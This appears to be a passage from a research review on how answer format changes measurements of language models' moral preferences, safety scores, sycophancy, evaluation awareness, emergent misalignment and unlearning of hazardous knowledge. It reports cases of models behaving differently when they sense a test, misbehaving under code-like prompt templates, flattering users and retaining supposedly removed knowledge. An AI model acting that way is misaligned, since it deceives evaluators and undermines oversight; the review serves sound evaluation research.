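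### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measure agreement differently. If every model rates one dilemma as easy and another as terrible, that shared order raises Huang's correlation between a model's ratings and its free text, but Hung's 12.4% excludes it. In Huang's study, ratings from two different configurations typically correlated at about 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.87 between ratings and free text within a configuration. Much of the agreement between formats could therefore come from moral judgements that most models share.

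At least one model kept a distinctive stance when the format changed. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured breaking the rules in several dilemmas where the other models opposed it. It did the same in free text, and its answers in the two formats had a correlation of 0.80.

The treatment of the shared order doesn't explain the whole difference. If we include it in Hung's study, the variances imply an average correlation of about 0.27 between the same model's scores on two instruments:

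$$r \approx \frac{0.188 + 0.028}{0.188 + 0.028 + 0.312 + 0.196 + 0.328/5} \approx 0.27$$

That is still far below 0.87, so the preferences really were less consistent than the moral judgements.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. Huang's formats all asked about the same two courses of action. Hung's instruments changed the task as well as the answer format, since giving up points to avoid a bad outcome is different from saying which of two outcomes is better. Averaged over the models, scores from choosing correlated at 0.99 with scores from predicting a choice, and scores from the two tasks with points correlated at 0.86 with each other. Scores from choosing correlated at only 0.01 and −0.29 with scores from the tasks with points. Hung acknowledges a mistake in the wording of the verbal scale, which could explain the negative value, but the value near zero comes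 from the numerical scale.

The subject matter may also contribute. People have written about moral dilemmas for centuries, and models may have seen these particular ones in training. They have probably seen much less text about how a language model should value its memory against its computing power. Neither study varied the subject while holding the tasks constant, so the size of this effect is unknown.

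### When models may answer "equal" or "depends"

A forced choice can turn indifference into an apparent preference, as it did when GPT-4o had to compare the value of lives without a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. In economics, a stated preference is what people say they want and a revealed preference is what their choices imply. For language models, both usually come from text. The researchers had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose actions in 3,000 described dilemmas. They ranked the values by how often each one won in each setting and correlated the two rankings.

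When models had to choose a side in both settings, the correlation varied widely between models. It generally rose when they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The researchers excluded the neutral answers, so the new ranking used only comparisons where the model chose a side. The earlier ranking had apparently included many weak or arbitrary answers because the models were forced to choose.

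When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Their values may still have influenced their choices. A model that answers "depends" in 95% of the dilemmas leaves only 150 decisions from which to rank 16 values, and those may be unusual cases. Answering "depends" also doesn't mean that a model gives two values equal weight. A model might consistently protect privacy unless someone is in danger, and "depends" would then be the accurate answer to an abstract question about privacy and safety.

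The format may also have affected how often models chose neutral answers. In the prompts, "equal" was always option C and "depends" was always option D, so a preference for a letter or position could have raised or lowered their share. Some models chose a neutral answer almost every time. In Huang's study, the free-text prompt required a decision, and models nearly always made one. Whether a model appears to have a stance can therefore depend on whether the prompt allows a neutral answer.

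Many comparisons of stated and revealed preferences change the content of the question as well as the format, so the gaps they find aren't format effects. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), models answered yes/no questions about general principles and then chose between A and B in specific scenarios. The probability of following a principle differed between the two kinds of question by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in one pair of prompts, the model first said whether people put looks before money when choosing partners, then played Peter and chose between two women. The model can answer these differently without being inconsistent, because Peter can differ from people in general.

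*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme result from a test called STONIC. Across 14 configurations, the median rank correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and the same model's free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. This comparison has the same problem, because the questionnaire and the situations differ in content as well as format. *GYROval* also reports that earlier studies disagree about forced choice. Some found that removing it strengthened a model's apparent cultural values, while another found fairly consistent answers in multiple-choice and open questions.

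### A stable stance, a constructed one or none

Suppose a model has a stable stance, but forced choices measure it badly. Then its answers to balanced versions of the question should agree across formats, and the errors should be concentrated on close calls. The results on moral dilemmas mostly fit these two predictions. Under the same assumption, making an option better should never make the model less likely to choose it.

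In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested that prediction in response to a 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge as models grow. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. GPT-5.4 chose each version at least as often as the next worse one in only 41.3% of these series without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The standard is strict, because one small drop in the rate at which a model chooses the improving versions makes a whole series fail, and with 20 trials per comparison a single changed answer moves that rate by five points. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a precise and stable ranking of outcomes.

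If the question constructs the stance, answers would be repeatable within one kind of task but change with another, as happens when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Most of the welfare preferences fit this pattern. Choosing and predicting a choice produced almost identical rankings, which random answers would not do, but neither ranking carried over to the tasks with points. A stable preference could produce the same pattern if the tasks measure different things, such as which outcome a model ranks higher and how much it would give up to avoid an outcome.

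If a model has no stance, its answers should depend mainly on labels, order and chance, and it should usually choose a neutral option when one is offered. A lack of stance is plausible for some models and some close calls, but it can't be true of moral judgement in general, because ratings and free-text answers agree.

The best explanation can also differ between questions put to the same model. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the dependability of differences between models was 0.89 for keeping human oversight and 0.77 for accepting criticism. It was zero for deletion of weights, memory across conversations, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. Zero means that no difference between the models was consistent across the five instruments, though the models could still have had preferences about these outcomes.

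Some of these preferences already matter for policy. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of retired models, interviewing each model before retirement and publishing its answers. According to Hung, the preference such an interview records depends on both the model and the questions. Hung also ran a version of the interview, but it produced transcripts and no scores, so its agreement with the other instruments is unknown.

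## How far do safety scores move with the answer format?

On the same safety questions, models from early 2026 scored about 5 to 20 percentage points higher when they answered in their own words than when they chose a letter. For one model the gap on a single test was 33 points, and the format also changed which model scored best. Some of these differences may come from scoring, because a program graded the letters and a model judge graded the prose. But the format can also change how a model behaves, most clearly in models that picked up bad behaviour from narrow training.

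### The same questions as letters and as prose

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions, with and without answer options. The questions came from five tests, three of which concern safety. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people from different groups. Some passages don't contain the answer to the question, and an unbiased model should say so. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, a user expresses a strong opinion and asks for the model's view, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree. MMLU and ten factual questions about AI served as comparisons.

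Each model answered every question in two ways per format, once directly and once by combining three separate answers, for a total of 4,400 evaluations. Higher scores are safer or more accurate:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
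| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Scores on MMLU are higher with multiple choice, as is usual for factual questions, but scores on the three safety tests are lower. The ten questions about AI are too few to show much, since the confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

These gaps reflect the whole protocol, including the scorer. A model judge graded the prose answers using separate criteria for each test. Equal leniency on every test can't explain the pattern, because it would also have raised the open scores on MMLU. The judge could still have been lenient only on the safety tests. A language model checked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but the check was small and involved no human grader. Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to differences in the models' underlying safety. The experiment can't establish this, because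 the models may also have behaved differently in the two formats.

About four fifths of the gap between formats on BBQ came from the 28 questions whose passage contains the answer. Models got 91.1% of these right in multiple choice and 99.3% in the open-ended format. "Cannot be determined" is a wrong answer to these questions in multiple choice, but the judge's criteria in a follow-up check counted expressions of uncertainty as safe. If the main criteria did the same, an overcautious reply could fail in multiple choice and pass in the open-ended format. This was probably rare, because 320 of the 600 open-ended answers hedged, exactly the number given to questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer. However, the published summary doesn't record which answers hedged.

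The sycophancy results varied most between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 pp |

GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic in prose. If a company required a score of at least 50%, only GPT-5.2 would pass in multiple choice, but GPT-5.2, Opus and Mistral would all pass in prose.

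One possible reason is that the options include the answer the user wants to hear, whereas in an open answer the model has to come up with it. Prose also lets a model discuss both sides without agreeing with either, and the score then depends on how the judge treats such a reply. Asking for prose while showing the options would help separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

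### When software removes the options

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or divides a task into parts. A scaffold can change the format of a question without the evaluator noticing. In a larger experiment of 60,112 evaluations, Gringras tested six models directly and in three scaffolds. Averaged over four safety tests, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. The rate was almost the same when they could reason and use tools in steps (75.1%) or when a second call criticised the first answer (75.0%). With a scaffold called map-reduce, it fell to 68.6%.

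Map-reduce first calls the model to split the question into sub-tasks. Further calls, the workers, each handle one sub-task without seeing the original question. A final call receives the workers' answers together with the original question and its options, and chooses a letter. Gringras recorded the prompts of 150 runs, some of them on questions that never had options. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the first-call prompts but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts, so nearly all the workers were answering open questions. An evaluator who looks only at the original question and the final letter would miss this, because they see an ordinary multiple-choice test.

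To measure how much the missing options mattered, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

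Open answers scored higher than letters on TruthfulQA, but the scaffold that hid the options lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%. These results don't conflict, because a worker in the scaffold answers only a fragment of the question, and the last call has to match the fragments to a letter. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop. On a set of 200 questions, asking models to reason step by step with the options in view changed their accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points.

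The averages also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce barely changed the average (+0.4 points), but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The scaffold with a critic kept the options and had little effect on the overall average, but it lowered accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer from 84.9% to 67.9%, perhaps because a critic looking for bias favours "cannot be determined". An evaluator therefore can't assume a scaffold is harmless just because it preserves the format.

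Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus, which could have favoured that model. Leaving Opus out reduces the loss from map-reduce to 5.6 points.

### Three formats and two rankings

Changing the format can also reverse the order of models on a bias test. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 BBQ questions about gender in three formats: multiple choice, agreement with a statement on a numerical scale, and open answers. Mistral 7B was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers.

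One of their examples shows how erratic the answers can be. A girl finds her mathematics class too easy, while a boy fears failing because the subject is too hard for him. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from the options but wrote "The boy" in its open answer. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths. Mistral chose the boy from the options but wrote in its open answer that the text didn't directly indicate this.

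The way the bias score works explains part of the change between formats. Each answer counts as +1 if it fits the stereotype, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if the model says it can't tell. For questions without an answer in the passage, the average is

$$s = (1-a)(2p-1)$$

where *a* is the share of "can't tell" answers and *p* is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. Suppose *p* is 0.7 in both formats. If the model says it can't tell 40% of the time in multiple choice, its score is 0.24. If it does so 90% of the time in prose, its score is 0.04. The model now gives far fewer stereotyped answers, which is a real improvement on these questions, but it leans towards the stereotype as strongly as before whenever it commits itself.

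Merzlyakova and colleagues found that the models gave more "can't tell" answers in prose. However, the model that classified the replies put refusals and off-topic answers in the same category, so the lower scores could partly reflect how it sorted them.

The numerical scale can also hide bias when ratings are averaged. A model that strongly agrees with stereotypes in half of the cases and with their opposites in the other half averages zero, as does a model that always picks the midpoint. On the questions without an answer, all three models averaged near zero but gave many extreme ratings.

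The scale also changes the task, because a model rates a statement about one person at a time and can agree that both people are bad at maths. The comparison between multiple choice and open answers is cleaner, and in it Mistral's change of rank was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking for reasons. The study tested only three models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, so it shows that a ranking can reverse but not how often this happens in larger models.

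### An early explanation

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared open-ended and multiple-choice answers to safety questions from 14 models that are now obsolete. The models' open-ended answers were safe 85% to 100% of the time, but their multiple-choice scores ranged from 11% to 96%. A general weakness at multiple choice doesn't fully explain this gap, since the models averaged 76% on science questions with options and 82% without.

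Wang and colleagues proposed that safety training had not carried over from one format to the other. A model's initial training on large amounts of text gives it skills it can use in many formats, but its safety training was narrower and mostly covered replies to open questions. In their view, some models had therefore memorised the style of a safe reply without learning which content is safe.

They tested this by training two models further on safe answers to the open questions. Both models then answered every open question safely. On multiple choice, one model's score rose from 17% to 29% and the other's fell from 11% to 7%. This is good evidence that safety training in one format can fail to improve answers in another.

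The original gap is less convincing because the multiple-choice safety test had a stricter rule. A model passed a question only if it chose the safe option in every order the researchers tried, and they describe no such rule for the science questions. A model that always picked the first option would fail every safety question but still get some science questions right. The gap was also small in the best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 96% with options and 100% without. The sycophancy results from 2026 would fit the same explanation, but showing the model a flattering option could also explain them.

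### Can a quiz format reveal that it is a test?

Multiple-choice questions are common in tests and rare in ordinary conversations with a chatbot, so a model could recognise a test from the format alone. The ability to distinguish tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

Models can often tell evaluations from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of both and asked which was which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The test doesn't measure whether models think about the distinction unprompted or act on it.

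Some researchers have also looked for evaluation awareness in hidden states, by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages. The two kinds of text differ in format as well as purpose, so a probe could succeed by recognising the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a crossed design in Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. A second probe learned from all four combinations of format and purpose. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as an evaluation:

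| Prompts | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to recognise the quiz-like format rather than the writing style. It almost never labelled users' messages as evaluations when they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone.

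The second probe made far fewer mistakes, which suggests that the hidden states also contain information about purpose. But the probe may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset of dialogues, and one model had rewritten all the users' messages.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) later found the same reliance on format in models' own judgements. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, they asked open-weight models to classify the prompts from Devbunova's crossed design. The best AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, about chance, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat records.

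Yet Nayan and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't depend on exact wording. They trained a probe on questions in which the model has to work out whether it is being tested or in real use, then evaluated the probe on reworded versions of other such questions. Its AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where the rewording reduced Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. The hidden states therefore contained information about the context that Gemma did not use in its answers. But rewording is a milder change than turning a chat message into a quiz, so this doesn't show that the signal would survive every change of format.

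The signal can also affect safety. Nayan and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates evaluation from real use, which changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points either way. Random pushes had no such effect. The model became safer when pushed towards "real use" and less safe when pushed towards "evaluation", the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only in tests.

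Describing the situation in the prompt also gave a mixed result. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. Telling models that a grader would assess the reply lowered it to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test-like format always makes a model look safer. None of these experiments shows that answering with a letter changes a model's safety because the model recognises a test.

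The result also depended on how responses were scored. Of the 140 comparisons between a changed prompt and the original, 21 were statistically significant with a model judge but only one with a keyword search. Gringras likewise found that using keywords to detect refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings about scaffolds.

### Misbehaviour tied to the form of the reply

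Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of their experiments, prompts that resembled the coding tasks raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

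Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies for misalignment remove it or only hide it. One remedy is to mix ordinary helpful examples into the insecure code used for training. GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the instructions asked for a reply in a code-like template, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The questions were general, such as how to make money quickly, so the template had changed the substance of the advice.

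Another remedy is to train the model on harmless examples afterwards. With 10,000 such examples, misaligned answers became very rare in both formats, but they were still about ten times as common with the template (0.41%) as without it.

The template mentioned code and also set the form of the reply, so the topic may have contributed. In another experiment, the cue was the topic alone. Format is therefore one of several ways a prompt can resemble the training data.

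Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data instead. They rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. The rewritten data produced 52.5% fewer misaligned answers on average. They also measured how far a test prompt *x* was from the training data, using the model's hidden states before the harmful training:

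$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \mu)$$

Here *h<sub>x</sub>* is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and μ is the average hidden state for the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more misaligned answers. The correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the best correlation. Distance also did not predict the effect of paraphrasing a prompt or adding random tokens to it.

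In these models, a change of format can apparently activate behaviour learned elsewhere, not just change how the model expresses the same answer. Researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in released models. It does show that evaluators can miss the problem if they use only standard chat questions. Evaluators who don't know what was in the training data may have little idea which formats to try.

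### What can a score in one format support?

A safety score measures how a model behaved on particular questions, in a particular format and with a particular scorer. Researchers can also use it to compare two versions of a model under the same conditions, though an improvement may not extend to other formats. The two models that *Fake Alignment* trained to give perfect open answers still answered most multiple-choice questions unsafely.

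Which format is more informative depends on how people will use the model. An agent that selects actions from a menu does something like a multiple-choice test, while a chatbot mostly writes prose. A multiple-choice score also doesn't show whether a model would refuse a dangerous request in open use, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) points out for tests of hazardous knowledge. If the model will run inside a scaffold, evaluators need to test it there and inspect the prompts sent in each call.

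Different answer formats sometimes give similar results. On moral dilemmas, they produced much the same ranking of cases once the yes/no questions were balanced. But the sycophancy scores show that evaluators have to check this for each test and model.

Even an average of several safety tests isn't known to be reliable enough to justify releasing or withholding a model. Gringras estimated how reliably such an average would distinguish models, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and got 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

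If the scorer is right, a harmful answer in one format proves that the model can produce it in that format, whatever its other scores are. But a clean result is weaker evidence about formats the evaluator didn't try, as GPT-4o's answers in the code-like template showed.

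## Does failure in one format show that knowledge is absent?

Failure in one format is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Models trained to forget a fact often fail when asked for it directly but still pick it from a list. Some fail the direct question because the training damaged their ability to write. Success is usually better evidence that the knowledge is there, as long as the model couldn't have worked out the answer from the options.

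Unlearning is a good test case, because researchers decide in advance which knowledge should disappear and then have to check whether it has.

### How researchers make a model forget

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Researchers choose a forget set, the material to remove, and a retain set, the material to keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, describe the task as minimising

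$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The first term falls as the model forgets the forget set *D<sub>f</sub>*, the second rises if it loses the retain set *D<sub>r</sub>*, and λ sets the balance between them.

Unlearning methods use different criteria for forgetting. Gradient ascent makes the text of the forget set less probable, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) does so more conservatively, using the original model as a reference. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's hidden states towards a random direction when it processes the forget set. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know". A model could satisfy any of these criteria and still have the knowledge in a form that the training didn't affect.

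The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge or knowledge related to it, and the researchers removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publication. An unlearning method does well if it brings a model's WMDP score down towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the model's scores on general tests stay up.

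Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They don't conclude that a model with a high score could help, since it may recall the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Yet they also criticise private tests of a few specific threats because poor performance on them doesn't guarantee safety. The same objection applies to a test in a single format. Researchers still rely on WMDP accuracy, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used it in November 2026 to judge a new unlearning method.

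### One model, several verdicts

Even with the questions fixed, the evaluator has to decide how to read the answer. One WMDP question asks which animal a study used to assess chronic kidney failure, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as the options. The question doesn't name the study, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks biology knowledge. A model might give the letter for rats a probability of 0.6, more than any other letter. Without the list in the prompt, the same model might give the word "mice" a higher log-probability (−5.4) than "rats" (−6.1). If the correct answer is rats, an evaluator would count the model as knowing it under the first method but not the second.

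In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgotten knowledge would return after unlearned models were trained further on other material. On WMDP's biology questions, these models scored close to the original model when the most probable letter was taken as the answer. Accuracy recovered much less when the most probable option text was used instead, particularly in models unlearned with NPO. An evaluator who scored only letters would conclude that the unlearning had been superficial, even though scoring the option text might have led them to call it a success.

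Another of their tests measured memorisation in three ways, with three different results. When the correct letter only had to be more probable than the other three letters, unlearning made little difference. When it had to be the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, both RMU and NPO appeared to work well. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still lowered the success rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

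The first two readouts can disagree because unlearning can make all four letters improbable while leaving the correct one slightly ahead. The model then passes by one rule and fails by the other. The same problem arose in the forecasting example, where the permitted numbers held almost none of the probability. Feng and colleagues tested only a few unlearning methods, mostly on one 7-billion-parameter model, so their results show that the choice of readout can change the verdict but not how often it does.

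### Forgetting the question but not the answer

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how far forgetting spreads from one format to another. They had Llama 3 8B forget 200 famous people and asked about them in four formats. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the fill-in questions. The spelling questions covered the same facts as the plain ones but required the answer one character at a time. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer, relative to its original value:

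| Method | Plain question | Spelled out | Fill-in | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 46.1% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| Gradient ascent | −42.5% | −14.6% | −49.0% | −20.0% |
| NPO | −46.8% | −17.3% | −53.4% | −19.6% |
| Rejection tuning | −58.1% | −19.2% | −34.0% | −5.7% |

The multiple-choice figures slightly understate how much the two methods removed, because even a model without the knowledge gives the correct letter some probability. If there were four options, only the probability above 25% could disappear. Gradient ascent removed 31% of that portion and rejection tuning 9%, still far less than in the fill-in questions.

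Rejection tuning barely taught the model to forget these people. On plain questions about things the model was supposed to remember, it also reduced the probability of correct answers by 48.1%. The model had mostly learned to refuse a certain kind of question. In multiple choice, where "I don't know" wasn't the expected form of reply, its performance fell by almost the same small amount on both sets (5.7% and 5.3%).

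Gradient ascent and NPO have a different weakness. Their training lowers the probability of an answer's words, but never that of the letter that stands for the answer in a multiple-choice list. Ye and colleagues therefore conclude that these methods may suppress particular tokens without removing the knowledge behind them. They instead proposed editing the model to treat one person as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. This method reduced the probability by 71.5% in plain questions but by only 24.5% in multiple choice, so its effect also depended on the format.

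Scientific claims produced a similar pattern. For *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer science papers. They then made OLMo 3 7B forget the first set, using gradient ascent on that set and ordinary training on a retain set. These are the error rates afterwards:

| Question type | Set used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims |
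|---|---|---|
| True/false | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Judging a statement and a reason for it | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| Fill-in | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |

The first true/false result alone doesn't show that the claims were gone. A model that had simply lost them would guess and be wrong about half the time, but this one was wrong about two thirds of the time. The sample questions suggest a reason, because each claim has two true/false statements with opposite answers, one in each set. If most of the correct answers in the first set were "true", the model could have learned to say "false", which would also explain its perfect score on the second set. When Paul and colleagues used the second set for unlearning instead, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 1.0% on the first set and 49.5% on the second.

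The sample fill-in questions also give two possible answers in brackets, so they are closer to a choice than to free recall. In a separate check with 50 open questions, the correct answers became less likely after unlearning, so the effect wasn't limited to formats with options. That check didn't measure whether the model could still write the answers.

### Failure without forgetting

A model can also fail because unlearning broke something else. Fan and colleagues applied 12 methods to Llama 3 8B and tested the results on WMDP with multiple choice and with written answers. For the written answers, another model judged whether the reply implied the reference answer. They also compared NPO and RMU in a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B:

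| Model and method | WMDP, letter | WMDP, written | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, NPO | 36% | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RMU | 32% | 34% | 76% | 90% |

The NPO and RMU versions of Llama look equally ignorant of the dangerous material when they answer by letter. When the answer must be written out, the NPO model is correct 2% of the time, compared with 70% for the original model. That score doesn't necessarily mean NPO removed more knowledge than RMU did, because a model that can't write coherent answers would fail a written test on any subject. In an example that Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model's written answer is a single nonsense word repeated over and over. In Qwen, NPO left a model that couldn't solve any of the school mathematics problems when it had to write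 out the solution, even though it scored 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

The written scores also require caution. In the same example, the original model's written answer begins with "B.", which suggests that the prompt still included the options. If it did, RMU's 16% would be no better than guessing. A model trained with another method to respond like a novice scored 38%, so at least that model probably kept some of the knowledge.

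Unlearning causes general damage often enough that researchers have to check for it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that work with images and text and found that, without careful tuning, many unlearning runs harmed the knowledge meant to be kept as much as the knowledge meant to be removed.

### Separating removed from obscured knowledge

Asking several types of question can reveal more than asking any one type. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to distinguish knowledge that a model has lost from knowledge hidden under false information. One model, called the obscured model here, was trained on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. For example, it learned various wrong birthplaces for the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Another, called the flattened model here, was trained to give every option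 in multiple-choice questions about the target the same probability.

The researchers measured uncertainty with the entropy of the model's choice:

$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

With five options, *H* is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one option and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if it assigns equal probability to all five.

| Test | Original | Obscured | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an open question | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
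| Accepts a true statement | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Rejects a false statement | 52–70% | 0% | 34–42% |
| Picks the right option of five | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Entropy over the five options | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The obscured model usually answered open questions wrongly, which could be mistaken for forgetting. When given a list of possible answers, it picked the right one well above the 20% of the time expected by chance. Its perfect score on true statements doesn't by itself show knowledge, because it also marked every false statement as true.

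The flattened model looks much more like one that never had the knowledge, but two of its results are weaker evidence of this than they appear. Sun and colleagues trained it to produce equal probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so its entropy of 1.61 shows that the training worked. They also adjusted the training until the model refused to write about the target, so the high refusal rate is partly a result of that adjustment.

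The yes/no questions are a more independent test, and on them the flattened model still accepted true statements 12 to 20 points more often than false ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a name can hint at a nationality, which would help a model that knew nothing else. The difference could also be partly due to chance, because there were only 23 true statements. The researchers see no clear boundary between removing knowledge and obscuring it.

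### Why success usually counts for more

Some arithmetic shows when a success is more informative than a failure. Let *a* be the chance that a model with the knowledge answers correctly in a given format, and *g* the chance that a model without it does. A correct answer favours presence by a factor of *a*/*g*, and a wrong one favours absence by a factor of

$$\frac{1-g}{1-a}$$

For an open question about an obscure fact, the chance of a correct answer might be *a* = 0.6 if the model knows the fact and *g* = 0.01 if it doesn't. A correct answer then favours the model knowing the fact by 60 to 1, while a wrong answer favours it not knowing by only about 2.5 to 1. For a multiple-choice question with *a* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.25, a single correct letter is poor evidence of knowledge, favouring it by only 3.6 to 1, while a wrong letter favours its absence by 7.5 to 1.

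The second calculation assumes that a model with the knowledge nearly always shows it, but unlearning undermines that assumption. If the training makes the model avoid the correct letter, *a* might fall to 0.3, and a wrong answer would then favour absence by only 1.07 to 1.

Adding questions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show whether failures come from missing knowledge or something else. Lucky guesses are largely independent and average out over a few hundred questions, so a score far above chance must have another cause. The causes of failure, however, can affect every question at once. A model that refuses all questions about Wattenbach will fail every one, whether there are ten or a thousand. Feng and colleagues draw the same distinction for memorisation tests, where a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present but a negative one is inconclusive.

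However, a model can also get the answer from the options, through elimination or the cues described earlier. When Feng and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, its score also rose on questions about other, unseen invented authors, so it must have learned something about how the questions and answers are usually written. A high score after unlearning should therefore be compared with a better baseline than blind guessing, ideally the score of a model that never trained on the forgotten material.

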